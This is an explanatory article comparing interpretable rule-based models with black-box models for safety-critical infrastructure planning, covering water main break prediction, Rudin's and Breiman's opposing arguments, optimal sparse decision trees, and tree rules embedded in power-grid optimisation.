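# Interpretable Rule-Based Models and Black-Box Models in Safety-Critical Infrastructure Planning

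## What infrastructure planners predict and which models they use

Infrastructure planning here means deciding which pipes, cables and other assets to inspect, repair or replace before they fail. Utilities and public authorities make these decisions, and most cannot afford to replace all their ageing equipment. Barfuss (2023), in *Water Main Break Rates in the USA and Canada*, surveyed 802 water utilities and estimated that the two countries have about 260,000 water main breaks a year. On average, the utilities judged 19.4% of their mains to be past their useful life, with no funds to replace them. Most aim to replace about 1% of the network each year, and they have to choose which pipes to replace largely without seeing them, because the pipes are underground.

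Predictive models help with that choice. Some are short enough to print on a card, while others combine thousands of numbers in a way that not even the people who built them can follow. A wrong choice can flood a street, start a fire or leave lead in drinking water, so it matters how many failures a model misses. It also matters whether the engineers who approve its list can tell why a pipe is on it. Researchers disagree about whether a utility can have a model that both misses few failures and makes sense to its engineers, and about which should take priority if it can't.

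### From old records to a ranked list

Syracuse, New York, has about 500 miles of water mains, which break about 200 times a year. Every three years, the city can afford to replace the mains under 52 of its 5,263 blocks. *Using Machine Learning to Assess the Risk of and Prevent Water Main Breaks* (Kumar, Rizvi and colleagues, 2018) describes how a team from the city and several universities built a model to choose those blocks.

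The team began with repair work orders from 2004 to 2015, digital maps of the pipes, soil surveys, property tax rolls, and field notebooks up to a century old with hand-drawn sketches of the mains. The city's map gave the age, diameter and material of only 2% of the mains. An intern typed in the relevant notebooks, and the team filled other gaps with assumptions that affect any model built on the records, interpretable or not. It used the year a house first appeared on the tax roll as the installation year of the pipe outside, and assumed that pipes laid before 1920 were cast iron.

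The team then chose to predict whether a main on a given block would break within three years. They trained each candidate model on the records up to a certain date and tested it on the three years that followed, which is how the city would have to use it. The chosen model gave every block a risk score, and the budget covered the 52 blocks with the highest scores. City staff compared the ranked list with their road ratings so that they could replace a weak main before repaving the street above it. Electricity planners work in much the same way. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) describes an effort to predict grid failures in New York City from cable records that went back to the 1890s.

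United States rules require gas distribution companies to "estimate and rank the risks" to their pipelines. The regulator's guidance to its inspectors, PHMSA's *Gas Distribution Pipeline Integrity Management Enforcement*, defines risk as the likelihood of an event times its consequence. Consequence depends on factors such as operating pressure, population density and whether a school or hospital is nearby. Learned models mostly estimate the likelihood. *Utilizing machine learning to prevent water main breaks by understanding pipeline failure drivers* (2020) describes a project at Western Water, an Australian utility, that calculated a failure probability for every main in every year to 2037. The utility was to multiply this probability by a separate consequence factor.

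### Why planning differs from real-time control

*Practical Application of Machine Learning to Water Pipe Failure Prediction* (Laven, 2024) groups a water utility's plans by time horizon. Master plans cover 25 to 50 years and set how much money to reserve. Capital plans cover three to ten years and identify the pipes to replace. Annual operating plans budget for repairs. *An evolution of statistical pipe failure models for drinking water networks* (Barton, Hallett and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the field and found that most pipe models support annual or longer-term planning and that few support anything shorter.

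Infrastructure planning allows time for human review that real-time control does not. A protective relay has to disconnect a faulty power line in a fraction of a second, and a pump controller has to respond as pressure changes. Nobody can read even a short model's reasoning in that time, so safety has to come from testing beforehand and from equipment that fails safely. Planners have weeks, so an engineer can ask why a pipe ranks so high, check the old work orders, send someone to inspect it, and remove it from the list. But a planning mistake can also go unnoticed for years, until a pipe wrongly left off the list bursts. Evidence about oversight in one setting therefore may not apply to the other.

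### How the models turn records into predictions

Utilities used rule-based models long before machine learning. According to Laven, each utility traditionally writes its own formula for rating the condition of its pipes, for example from A to F or from 1 to 10, and the rules often rely on something as simple as a pipe's age. Barton and colleagues consider such expert rules easy to use and tolerant of missing data, but rarely optimal because they are based on opinion. Statistical models followed, and in 1979 Shamir and Howard published one of the first, in which the break rate grows exponentially with age: N(t) = N(t₀) × exp(A(t − t₀)), where N is the number of breaks per year for a given length of pipe, t₀ a reference year, and A a growth rate estimated from past breaks.

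Six kinds of model come up repeatedly in the dispute over readable and unreadable methods.

| Model | How it turns a pipe's record into a prediction |
|---|---|
| Rule list | It runs through if-then conditions in a fixed order and gives the prediction attached to the first one the pipe meets. |
| Decision tree | It sends the pipe down a branching series of yes-or-no questions to an end point, or leaf, which holds the prediction. |
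| Points score | It adds a few whole-number points for each risk factor present; a higher total means a higher risk. |
| Additive model | It has one curve per input, takes the height of each curve at the pipe's own value, and adds the heights. |
| Boosted trees | It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. |
| Neural network | It passes the inputs through layers of units, each of which forms a weighted sum and bends it with a fixed function before handing it on. |

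Two models related to these appear often in the pipe literature. Logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. A points score is roughly a logistic regression with the weights rounded so that a person can do the sum by hand. A random forest grows many decision trees independently and averages their predictions.

These differences matter because break rates do not always rise steadily with age. In records from six utilities, Laven found that break rates for many materials peak somewhere between 20 and 50 years, then decline for decades before rising again. Neither Shamir and Howard's formula nor a single weight on age can produce that shape. An additive model can fit it with a curve, a points score can approximate it with age bands, and a tree can split the age range in several places. The effect of soil can also vary by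 material. In Barfuss's survey, ductile iron broke about six times as often in highly corrosive soil as in mild soil. Cast iron broke a little over twice as often, though the correlation was much weaker. A plain additive model uses one soil curve for all materials, so it will miss this difference unless its builder adds a joint term for soil and material. Rules and trees handle it easily because they can combine conditions on both.

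Boosted trees can pick up a great many such combinations, which gives them their reputation for accuracy but also makes them hard to read. The Syracuse model took the form f(x) = β₁h₁(x) + β₂h₂(x) + … + β₁₀₀h₁₀₀(x), where x is the record of a block, each h is a small tree and each β is the weight on that tree. Each tree could be up to three questions deep, with at most seven questions and eight leaves. One such tree is easy to read, but all hundred together can hold 700 questions and 800 leaf values, and the score for a single block is the weighted sum of a hundred of those values. Neural networks are no easier to read. Even a small one, with ten inputs and a single layer of twenty units feeding one output, has 241 adjustable numbers, none of which stands for anything an engineer would recognise.

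*Risk-based Renewal Prioritization Models (RPM) for Potable Water Pipeline Infrastructure Systems*, a 2025 dissertation, reviewed current methods for planning pipe renewal and found that the choice of algorithm tends to be ad hoc and that real-world validation is limited and often purely internal.

### Black boxes, explanations and degrees of readability

Rudin distinguishes two kinds of black box model, those too complicated for any human to comprehend and proprietary ones whose owners keep the calculation secret. A model can be one kind without being the other. A vendor could sell a three-line rule list as a secret product, and the utility that bought it could understand the model if the contract required the vendor to disclose the rules. The Syracuse team published its code, but its model sums a hundred trees, which is still too complicated for a person to follow.

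One response to complexity is a post-hoc explanation, a separate account, produced after training, of why the black box gave the output it did. Common forms are a second, simpler model that imitates the first and a ranking of inputs by how much they influenced the predictions. Both describe how the model behaves rather than how the pipe does. *Understanding Deterioration Random Effects for Causal Discovery in Infrastructure Management* (2026) points out that importance scores identify inputs associated with failure but cannot tell which of them cause it. If old pipes happen to lie under busy roads, a high score for traffic may reflect the pipes' age.

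Writers disagree about which models count as interpretable. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (Guidotti, Cinquini and colleagues, 2025) classifies neural networks as uninterpretable, along with ensembles (models that combine many others, as boosted trees do). Pipe specialists are more lenient. Laven calls tree-based models, including boosted trees, "relatively explainable", and Barton and colleagues prefer "grey-box" for machine-learning models whose behaviour engineers can study through importance measures and plots. But these measures and plots are post-hoc explanations, and engineers who use them are not reading the trees. Boosted trees are therefore black boxes if the test is whether a competent person can follow the calculation.

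Even by that test, interpretability is a matter of degree. Rudin describes a spectrum from fully transparent models to ones under only a light constraint, such as a requirement that predicted risk never fall as some input rises, and holds that the definition of interpretability depends on the field. She also cites the psychological finding that people can hold only about seven items in mind at once, give or take two. A model's size therefore matters as much as its form. A list of 300 rules may contain only plain if-then statements, but to understand why rule 250 applied to a pipe, a reader has to take in that the pipe didn't meet the conditions of the previous 249. Such a list may not be interpretable at all. The same is true of a decision tree ten questions deep, which can have 1,024 leaves. By contrast, a boosted model with only three trees of one question each would be easy to read.

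### An invented network of 1,000 pipes

In an invented example, a utility has 1,000 pipes, and 20 will break next year, but the utility does not know which ones. It can pay for 100 inspections, and inspecting a pipe in time prevents its break. One candidate model is a rule list with three rules and a default. Engineers could have written it from experience, or an algorithm could have found it by searching the records.

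| Conditions, taken in this order | Decision | Pipes | Breaks next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the pipe has broken at least twice in the past five years | Inspect | 30 | 5 |
| Otherwise, if it is cast iron, no wider than 150 mm, and has at least one break on record | Inspect | 40 | 3 |
| Otherwise, if it is ductile iron, over 40 years old, and in highly corrosive soil | Inspect | 30 | 1 |
| Otherwise | Do not inspect | 900 | 11 |

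The rules select 100 pipes for inspection, including 9 of the 20 that later break. The other candidate, a set of boosted trees, scores all 1,000 pipes, and the 100 with the highest scores include 10 of the 20. The capture rate is the share of later failures that fall among the assets a model ranked as most at risk, for a given inspection budget. It is 45% for the rules and 50% for the boosted trees. Inspecting 100 pipes at random would find two of the breaks on average, or 10%. The five-point difference between the two models comes from a single pipe, because there are only 20 breaks.

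A capture rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget. In the Syracuse tests, 32 of the 52 top-ranked blocks broke, a hit rate of 62%, but those 32 were only 7% of all the blocks that broke, because the budget covered 1% of the city. For a budget of one pipe in ten, Laven reports a "lift" of between five and six, which means that the top tenth of pipes had 50% to 60% of all breaks, five to six times its proportional share. The capture rates in the invented example are at the low end of that range or just under it. Breaks can be even more concentrated at the very top of a list. Conference slides from CWWA (2025), the Canadian Water and Wastewater Association, show a ranking of about 150,000 pipes in which the top 1% had 370 breaks per 100 miles, compared with a system average of 16. The number of breaks in the example is also realistic. If each pipe is as long as an average Syracuse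 block, the network has about 95 miles of main and 21 breaks per 100 miles a year, which is nearly twice the average of 11.1 that Barfuss found and about half the rate in Syracuse.

Pipe 417 in the invented network is cast iron, 150 mm wide, and dates from 1931. It broke once, eleven years ago. It has not broken twice in the past five years, so the first condition does not apply. The second applies because the pipe is cast iron, is no wider than 150 mm, and has a break on record, so it goes on the inspection list. The model never checks the conditions about ductile iron and soil. A reader can also see that without that one break, the default would have applied and the pipe would not have been inspected.

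Suppose the boosted trees put pipe 417 in 58th place, which also qualifies it for an inspection. Its score is the sum of a hundred leaf values, and the old break may have affected any number of them in combination with the pipe's age, width or soil. To find out how much the break mattered, an engineer can delete it from the record, run the model again and compare the two scores. The result applies only to pipe 417 as it stands. The same deletion might change the score by a different amount for a pipe of another age or in different soil, so the engineer would have to run the model again for that pipe.

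## The case for interpretable models

An engineer who doubts the rule list's choice of pipe 417 can check the conditions behind it. If the work order for the pipe's one old break actually describes the main across the street, the rule list no longer selects the pipe. The boosted trees give the engineer no such condition to dispute. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that when the stakes are high, organisations should therefore build models people can read instead of attaching explanations to black boxes, since such explanations cannot match the black box in every case.

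She argues that a well-made interpretable model is usually as accurate as a black-box model on structured records with meaningful inputs, such as a pipe's age and material. If that is even roughly true, the choice between them depends on what people can do with a model once they have it.

### Finding mistakes and adding what the records leave out

Utility records contain many guesses, and a model trained on them can present those guesses as patterns. The Syracuse team assumed that mains laid before 1920 were cast iron. If a short rule list had then flagged "cast iron, laid before 1920", a water engineer could have seen that the material was inferred from the date and had a few of the pipes inspected. In a model that sums a hundred trees, the same assumption could shift scores across the city without appearing as a statement anyone could question.

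In Rudin's medical example, researchers noticed that a neural network trained on X-rays was picking up the word "portable" in the image, which described the machine, not the patient. Such a model can do well on existing records and fail when a hospital buys new equipment. Rudin concedes that explaining the black box would also have exposed this flaw, so the example supports inspecting a model more than it supports making it fully readable. Her practical objection is that explaining a black box leaves the team with two models to troubleshoot.

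An example closer to public infrastructure is BreezoMeter's air-quality model, which Google used during the California wildfires of 2018. It rated the air as good when several other models rated it dangerous and people reported ash on their cars. Rudin remarks that nobody outside the company will ever find out why. But the obstacle there was secrecy, since outsiders could at least have rerun even a very complicated model on that day's data if the company had published it.

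Planners also know things that are not in the database. A contractor may have struck a main last month, or a crew may remember that one street floods every spring. An engineer who can read the model can check whether it already accounts for such a fact. If no rule involves excavation, the contractor's accident is new information, and the engineer can move the pipe up the list. With only a score from a black box, the engineer has to guess whether the score already reflects the accident, and may count it twice or not at all.

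Rudin gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The score leaves out the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to account for that themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it is missing. A vendor could fix this by publishing the list of inputs and keeping the calculation secret, but users need the calculation to see how much each input counts. The form of the model also affects how easily an engineer can weigh a missing fact, such as the contractor's accident. A rule list that ends in "inspect" or "do not inspect" provides no scale for this. With a points score, the engineer can compare the accident with a past break worth two points and decide whether it deserves more or less.

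COMPAS also illustrates how a long list of inputs makes data-entry errors more likely. It needs more than 130 facts about each person, which people type in. If each entry has a 1% chance of being wrong, and errors occur independently, a form with 130 entries has a 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, chance of containing at least one error. With three entries, the chance is about 3%.

It is less clear how far this applies to pipes. Utilities mostly draw their inputs from databases, so an error tends to remain for years and affect every model that uses the field. Most single errors in a long form change the result very little, while each input in a short rule list has more effect, so one wrong material code would take pipe 417 off the inspection list. The better argument for the short list is that an engineer can verify pipe 417's material, width and break history in a few minutes, and nobody will do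 that for 130 fields. This is an argument against long input lists more than against complicated arithmetic, since boosted trees can run on five inputs, and by Rudin's account the COMPAS calculation would itself be interpretable if its owner disclosed it.

Rudin's remaining argument is that readable models help analysts improve their data, which leads to better predictions. Researchers usually compare algorithms on a fixed dataset, where she finds that they differ little. In her view, this comparison misses the main benefit of readable models, because in real projects analysts fit a model, examine it, fix any errors they find in the data, and fit again. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls that power engineers in New York could comment on her team's readable models, and that their comments helped repair the dataset and define the problem more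 precisely. Her first-hand account is plausible, but nobody repeated the project with a black box and a good set of plots, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### A burden of proof for black boxes

Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well. The organisation that makes or sells the black box would be responsible for meeting this requirement, and selling one when an equally accurate interpretable model is available could count as false advertising. A weaker version of her proposal would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Vendors would then have to try those methods, and buyers could judge whether the gain in accuracy justifies the loss of interpretability. Rudin accepts that applying the full mandate too broadly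 could drive companies out of fields where machine learning would do some good.

The difficulty lies in the words "exists" and "same". A vendor's failure to find a readable model does not show that none exists, and vendors with a product to sell have little reason to look hard. The weaker version has the same problem, and Rudin relies on the threat of public criticism to keep vendors honest about the comparison they report.

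The meaning of "same" matters because the rule list and the boosted trees in the invented network differed by only one pipe. If the mandate required the rule list to match the black box exactly, a one-pipe difference due to luck would justify using the black box, whereas a margin would allow the rule list to be chosen. A utility applying the proposal would therefore have to set the margin, the inspection budget and the test years before anyone saw the results. The burden of proof matters most in close cases like this one, where it determines which model is favored.

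### How an algorithm finds a short tree or rule list

The proposal also assumes that someone can find the best interpretable model, which nobody could do for a long time. CART, the standard method for growing decision trees, dates from 1984 and is greedy. It picks the question that best separates the records, splits them, and repeats this in each group without revisiting earlier splits. Rudin says that methods of this kind might use 200 conditions where five would do. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites comparisons in which greedy trees were less accurate than the best possible trees by one to two percentage points on average, and by as much as ten on some datasets. Poor results from CART therefore don't show that decision trees in general are inaccurate.

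The newer methods state in advance what a good tree is. They look for the model f with the lowest value of

score(f) = (share of training records that f gets wrong) + λ × (size of f)

where size is the number of leaves in a tree or rules in a list, and λ (lambda) is the price of each one. Take λ = 0.01. A tree with four leaves and an 8% error rate scores 0.08 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.12. A tree with ten leaves and a 5% error rate scores 0.05 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.15. The lower score wins, so the method prefers the smaller tree, although it makes more mistakes.

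Checking every possible tree is impractical. Rudin guesses that for rule lists it might take a laptop until the end of the universe, even with a fairly small dataset. Branch-and-bound avoids this by proving that whole groups of trees cannot beat the best one found so far. Suppose the search has already found the four-leaf tree that scores 0.12. A tree with twelve leaves has a penalty of 0.12 even if it makes no mistakes, so at best it ties, and the search can drop every tree with twelve or more leaves without evaluating any of them. The search can also rule out trees before they are complete. If a partial tree has three settled leaves whose mistakes already come to 9% of all records, and at least one more leaf has to follow, its final score cannot be lower than 0.09 + 4 × 0.01 = 0.13, so the search can drop every tree that begins that way.

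Babbar and colleagues describe how the same reasoning applies within a branch. For any group of records, the search can always stop and make the group a single leaf. That leaf's score, λ plus its mistakes, is an upper bound on the group's best score. Splitting the group instead creates at least two leaves, so the score is then at least 2λ. Suppose the search is choosing the next split for cast-iron pipes, and splitting on width and stopping there would score 0.05. If earlier calculations have shown that the two groups created by splitting on soil must score at least 0.03 each, the total for soil is at least 0.06, and the search can discard every tree that splits on soil at that point. The bounds tighten as the search goes on. When they meet, the program has found a tree and proved that no other tree of the permitted depth scores lower on those records.

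CORELS, a program by Rudin and her collaborators, finds the best rule list for a dataset. On criminal records from Broward County, Florida, it took under a minute to find a list of three rules that use age, sex and the number of earlier offences. The list's error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which has 130-odd inputs. For points scores, a separate method searches whole-number weights between −10 and 10 and adds a penalty of λ for each nonzero weight. Rudin prefers this to rounding the weights of an ordinary logistic regression, which she says tends to give inaccurate scores.

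Exact methods can still handle only tens of inputs and fairly shallow trees. Babbar and colleagues noticed that a badly chosen question does the most harm near the top of a tree and very little near the leaves. Their program, SPLIT, therefore searches thoroughly at the top and greedily at the bottom, and runs more than 100 times faster than the exact methods with a negligible loss of quality. It accepts only yes-or-no inputs, so a person or an automatic procedure must first turn a pipe's age into questions such as "over 40 years?". The tree cannot split at 25 years unless that threshold is among those supplied.

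### What the size penalty hides

The proof of optimality holds only for the value of λ that the analyst chooses. Rudin describes λ as the accuracy one would give up to make the model one term shorter. Choosing it requires a judgement about people's patience and the consequences of mistakes, which can't be derived from the records. In the example above, the two trees tie at λ = 0.005, and the ten-leaf tree wins below that value. An analyst who sets λ at 0.01 has thus decided that six fewer leaves are worth three percentage points of error, or 30 more misclassified pipes in a network of 1,000. The engineers who receive the four-leaf tree can read all of it without learning that the analyst made this decision.

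Rare failures make the problem worse. In the invented network only 20 pipes in 1,000 break, and at λ = 0.01 each rule has to reduce the number of misclassified pipes by at least ten to offset its penalty. None of the rules would be kept, including the one for old ductile iron in corrosive soil, which identifies only one break. An empty list, which never recommends an inspection, misclassifies 20 pipes and scores 0.02. The three-rule list misses 11 breaks and flags 91 sound pipes for inspection, so it misclassifies 102 pipes and scores 0.102 + 0.03 = 0.132. The empty list is the best possible model by this measure.

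The remedy is to weight a missed break more heavily than a needless inspection. The three rules catch nine breaks but lead to 91 needless inspections, so even without the size penalty they are worth having only if one missed break counts for more than about ten needless inspections. For a utility, the choice of this weight matters more than the choice of λ. The people responsible for floods and budgets should choose the weight and record it next to the rules.

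Showing engineers several good models would also make the choice of model visible to them. The Rashomon set contains all models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best one, and it often includes many quite different trees. Babbar and colleagues extend their method to approximate this set, and *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) explores a way to list its members that a user can stop at any time. An engineer could then reject a tree that relies on a doubtful soil map in favour of one that scores almost as well without it. The analyst still sets the margin and the penalty, but has to do so openly.

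### Grid rules as constraints in an optimisation

Electricity networks offer a further reason to favour decision trees, one that rarely comes up in courts or hospitals. Grid operators decide how much each power station should produce by solving an optimisation problem to find the cheapest plan that satisfies a list of constraints. Some constraints, such as the limit on a line, are easy to write down. But determining whether the grid would survive the sudden loss of a line may take a long simulation, and an optimiser can't run one for every plan it considers. According to *Towards Probabilistic Dynamic Security Assessment and Enhancement of Large Power Systems* (2025), engineers have for decades trained decision trees to find the boundary between safe and unsafe states, often to give operational planners rules to follow. More recent work puts those rules directly into the optimisation.

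It starts with thousands of simulated grid states, each with the label "secure" or "insecure", on which the engineers train a tree. Suppose the tree has two secure leaves. A state reaches leaf 1 if the flow on line A is at most 400 MW and plant B produces at least 150 MW. It reaches leaf 2 if the flow on line A is above 400 MW and plant C produces at least 300 MW. Each path is a pair of inequalities, and a plan has to satisfy one pair or the other. To express "one or the other", the engineers give each leaf an on-off variable, z₁ and z₂, which can only be 0 or 1, and require that z₁ + z₂ = 1. They then write the conditions for leaf 1 as

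flow on A ≤ 400 + M(1 − z₁)
output of B ≥ 150 − M(1 − z₁)

where M is a large number, say 1,000. If z₁ = 1, the last term vanishes and the real limits apply. If z₁ = 0, the conditions become "at most 1,400 MW" and "at least −850 MW", which every plan meets, so leaf 1 has no effect and leaf 2 takes over. Standard software can solve problems of this form.

Cremer, Konstantelos and colleagues (2018), in *Sample-Derived Disjunctive Rules for Secure Power System Operation*, trained a decision tree on 500,000 simulated states of a standard 39-node test model of the New England grid. The tree misclassified at most 0.02% of the states in its tests. But when an optimiser used the tree's rules to plan for 100 different patterns of demand, at least 70% of the resulting plans were unacceptable, meaning that there was a line whose loss alone would have cut off customers.

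The two figures are compatible because they describe different populations. The test states were spread over the whole range of conditions, but an optimiser picks the cheapest permitted plan, which generally lies on the edge of the permitted region. Small errors in the tree's boundary are concentrated there. Cremer and colleagues solved the problem by moving every limit inwards. With a margin of 48 MW, all the plans were acceptable and cost about 1% more than those from a method that used the true limits. Any learned model would face this problem, interpretable or not, so a good average error rate is weak evidence that a model will be safe once an optimiser uses it to choose plans.

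Their tree had 200 leaves and was 14 questions deep, too large for anyone to follow as a whole. In *Sparse Oblique Decision Tree for Power System Security Rules Extraction and Embedding*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) set out to keep the rules understandable as well. Each question in an oblique tree compares a weighted sum of several quantities with a threshold, and they added a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. Adding the rules to the optimiser as constraints raised the share of secure plans on three model grids from 62.2% to 95.9%, from 76.0% to 85.1% and from 52.9% to 93.5%. On the last and largest grid, oblique trees without the penalty reached only 74.0%, so simplicity improved the plans in that case, as Rudin would expect.

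Both of those experiments concern dispatch, which operators repeat throughout the day and which is closer to real-time control than to planning. So does *Grid Frequency Stability Support Potential of Data Center* (2025), which converts an oblique tree into constraints on the schedule that determines which power stations run. The method reached investment planning in 2026, when He, Zhong and colleagues, in *Emergency-Aware and Frequency-Constrained HVDC Planning for A Multi-Area Asynchronously Interconnected Grid*, used tree rules to size the direct-current links between three regions of a test grid. If a large link fails, one region suddenly has too little power and its frequency drops. The planners wanted to keep every frequency deviation within 0.5 Hz.

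| Plan | Annualised cost (million dollars) | Largest frequency deviation (Hz) |
|---|---|---|
| No frequency rules | 715.13 | 4.89 |
| Tree rules, no emergency control | 779.52 | 0.49 |
| Tree rules with emergency control | 726.71 | 0.50 |
| Simplified engineering formula with emergency control | 725.65 | 0.72 |

The plan without frequency rules was the cheapest, but it relied on one 800 MW link, and the receiving region could not have absorbed the loss of that link. With tree rules and a scheme for emergency support between regions, the plan met the limit and cost 1.6% more. Using the traditional formula saved about a million dollars, but the resulting plan broke the limit because the formula leaves out some of the ways real generators respond.

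This tree is small enough to examine, since it is three questions deep and uses six quantities. He and colleagues publish the learned weights, so an engineer can confirm that a larger loss of power counts against security and that more inertia (the energy stored in spinning machines, which slows a fall in frequency) counts in favour of it. On simulated emergencies close to the limit, the tree was right 98.8% to 99.2% of the time, compared with 99.2% to 99.4% for a neural network.

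Ren, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonic-Constrained Hosting Capacity of Active Distribution Networks Using ESS Compensation*, use a proof instead of trial and error to deal with the edge problem. They calculate how much wind power a typical British distribution network can accept before its inverters distort the voltage too much. The calculation needs the current from each wind farm, which depends on power and voltage through a curve that their optimiser can't handle directly. A 16-leaf tree divides the range into strips and approximates the curve with a flat plane in each. They shift each plane until a check of its four corners proves that the optimiser can never underestimate the current. The distortion limits reduced the network's capacity from 65.6 to 56.9 MW, and using batteries to cancel part of the distortion restored all of the lost capacity. The batteries produced this gain,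 while the tree kept the calculation conservative. The proof was possible because Ren and colleagues had an exact formula for the curve, whereas nobody has one for the stability boundary that Cremer's group had to learn from simulations.

A tree suits an optimiser because its boundaries are straight, which is as true of a tree with 200 or 2,000 leaves as of one small enough to read. Hou and colleagues mention earlier work by Cremer's group that embedded a whole ensemble of trees, and *Learning a Non-linear Surrogate Model for Multistage Stochastic Transmission Planning* (2026) rewrites a neural network as linear constraints inside a planning model. Black boxes can therefore go into an optimisation too, but they usually make it much bigger. A tree three questions deep has at most eight leaves and needs at most eight on-off variables each time the rules apply. The comparison network used by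 He has 192 hidden units, and the usual formulation gives each unit its own variable. Small models therefore have a real advantage in computing time, and they also tend to be the ones people can read. But all these results come from test networks, and none of them shows an engineer catching a mistake by reading the rules.

### Who would build such models, and who would sell them

Some critics object that interpretable models take too much skilled work, and Rudin grants much of this. Somebody who knows the field has to decide what counts as readable, construct meaningful inputs and solve a harder computing problem, and many organisations have no analyst trained to do this. A black box is easier when the data are clean and complete. But Rudin argues that in high-stakes work an analyst's time costs less than a flawed model.

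The computing part of the objection has weakened since Rudin first answered it. In her 2025 essay, she reports that programs now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Software may also take over some of the rule-writing. *World2Rules Learns Patterns of Unsafe Aircraft Behavior and Explains Potential Risks* (Lindahl, 2026) describes a Carnegie Mellon University system that learns readable safety rules from two years of aircraft and vehicle movements at 42 American airports and from incident reports. A neural component finds patterns and a symbolic component turns them into logical rules. But the head of the laboratory says that adapting the system to another field means teaching it that field's rules and behaviours, which again takes an expert.

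For utilities, the extra labour of building an interpretable model is probably smaller than it sounds, because most of the work comes before anyone picks an algorithm. Someone had to type in Syracuse's old field notebooks, for example, regardless of the model. The extra work is the time engineers spend reading draft models and objecting to them, and according to Rudin the benefit comes from that process. A small utility with no analyst can't do this work and will buy a model instead.

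Buyers depend on vendors to offer interpretable models, and Rudin is less hopeful about this. A company that charges for each prediction would lose its income if customers could calculate the predictions themselves. She sees no clear way to make money from a three-rule list that could replace COMPAS, and calls this the one obstacle that only policy can remove. She also thinks vendors have the wrong incentives, since they profit from a complicated secret model while others suffer when it is wrong. She suggests paying developers a lump sum and publishing the model, which she expects would appeal to academics and charitable foundations. She admits that BreezoMeter might never have developed its technology if it had been required to make its models public.

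Infrastructure may be an easier market for published models than criminal justice. A common defence of secrecy is that people would game a published score, but this concern doesn't apply to water mains. A rule list fitted to one city's pipes is also of limited use in another city with different soil and history, so a vendor could publish the rules and still earn money by cleaning each utility's records and fitting the model to them. A lump-sum payment suits this work badly because the rules need refitting every few years as pipes break and utilities replace them, and a developer who has already been paid and has published the model has no financial incentive to refit it.

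## The case for choosing the most accurate model

Paying engineers to read and correct draft rules makes sense only if the finished rules catch about as many failures as a black-box model. Some statisticians and philosophers would skip this review, test every candidate model on records kept out of its training, and use whichever predicts best.

### Breiman's conflict between accuracy and simplicity

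Leo Breiman, who helped invent CART and random forests, made the best-known case for choosing the most accurate model. Breiman (2001) wrote in *Statistical Modeling* that accuracy and interpretability "are in conflict" and that the soundest course is to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why". He had spent thirteen years as a consultant on problems such as forecasting Los Angeles smog twelve hours ahead. He complained that most statisticians assumed a simple formula for how nature had produced their data and drew conclusions from it, often without checking how well it predicted anything.

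Breiman compared single CART trees with random forests on ten datasets, and the forest made fewer errors on every one. The forest's error rate was 3.4% for letter recognition, compared with 12.4% for the tree. The gap was much smaller for diabetes, 24.2% against 25.3%. Pipe records are probably more like the diabetes data, since one pipe often fails while another with an identical record does not. Rudin replies that Breiman seems to have counted only linear formulas and unoptimised trees as simple models.

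Breiman also held that a black box can be the better guide to which inputs matter. He used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, so predicting that everyone would survive would be wrong 20.6% of the time. A logistic regression on all 19 inputs was wrong 17.4% of the time, and two of the inputs had the most prominent weights. A regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, which is worse than predicting that everyone survives. A random forest was wrong only 12.3% of the time. To see which inputs the forest depended on, Breiman shuffled the values of one input at a time among the patients and measured how much the error rate rose. Two other inputs stood out, and a forest using either one alone was wrong 14.3% of the time.

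The regression was readable, but its weights would have misled anyone who trusted them. A badly fitting set of rules about soil could mislead a water engineer in the same way. But the example also supports the case for interpretable models. Breiman fitted a logistic regression using only one of the forest's two inputs, which is about as readable as a model can be, and its error rate was 15.7%, lower than that of the full regression.

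Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scores at the company Fair, Isaac, answered Breiman in the same journal issue. He wrote that his clients insisted on models they could interpret and got accurate ones. One of his additive models, with 27 inputs and 162 weights, slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. It also beat a smaller traditional scorecard on the original test data and on data from one, two and three years later. Breiman dismissed the company's method as an exception. Hoadley's result partly supports both men, because his additive model was at least as accurate as the neural network, but a smaller model would have been less accurate.

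### Relying on processes nobody can explain

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for accuracy in medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and nobody is certain why lithium steadies mood. They had good reason to use both drugs because they could see that patients got better. London argues that careful testing deserves more trust than an explanation where knowledge of causes is patchy. In his view, choosing a less accurate model puts patients at risk, and a blanket preference for simpler models is "simply a lethal prejudice" without a benefit to offset that risk. *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) quotes that phrase and disputes it.

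London does not say this of every field. Structural engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to calculate whether it will stand, and he thinks people can reasonably expect them to explain their decisions. Pipe planning falls somewhere between structural engineering and medicine, but predicting breaks is closer to medicine. Chemists understand how iron corrodes, but nobody can calculate the year a particular buried main will break, because nobody knows enough about its bedding, its soil or how carefully a crew laid it.

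A theory of knowledge called reliabilism supports London's position. On this theory, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, whether or not the believer can explain the process. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, apply it to medical software under the name computational reliabilism. They call for more evidence than a single accuracy figure. Developers should compare the software's results with known solutions and experimental data, check that the results do not depend on some arbitrary feature of the model, look at how similar systems have performed in use, and have experts assess the whole. A utility could do this with boosted trees by testing them on data from later years, retraining them with slightly different assumptions about missing pipe materials, asking other cities how their models have performed, and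 having engineers look for absurd rankings.

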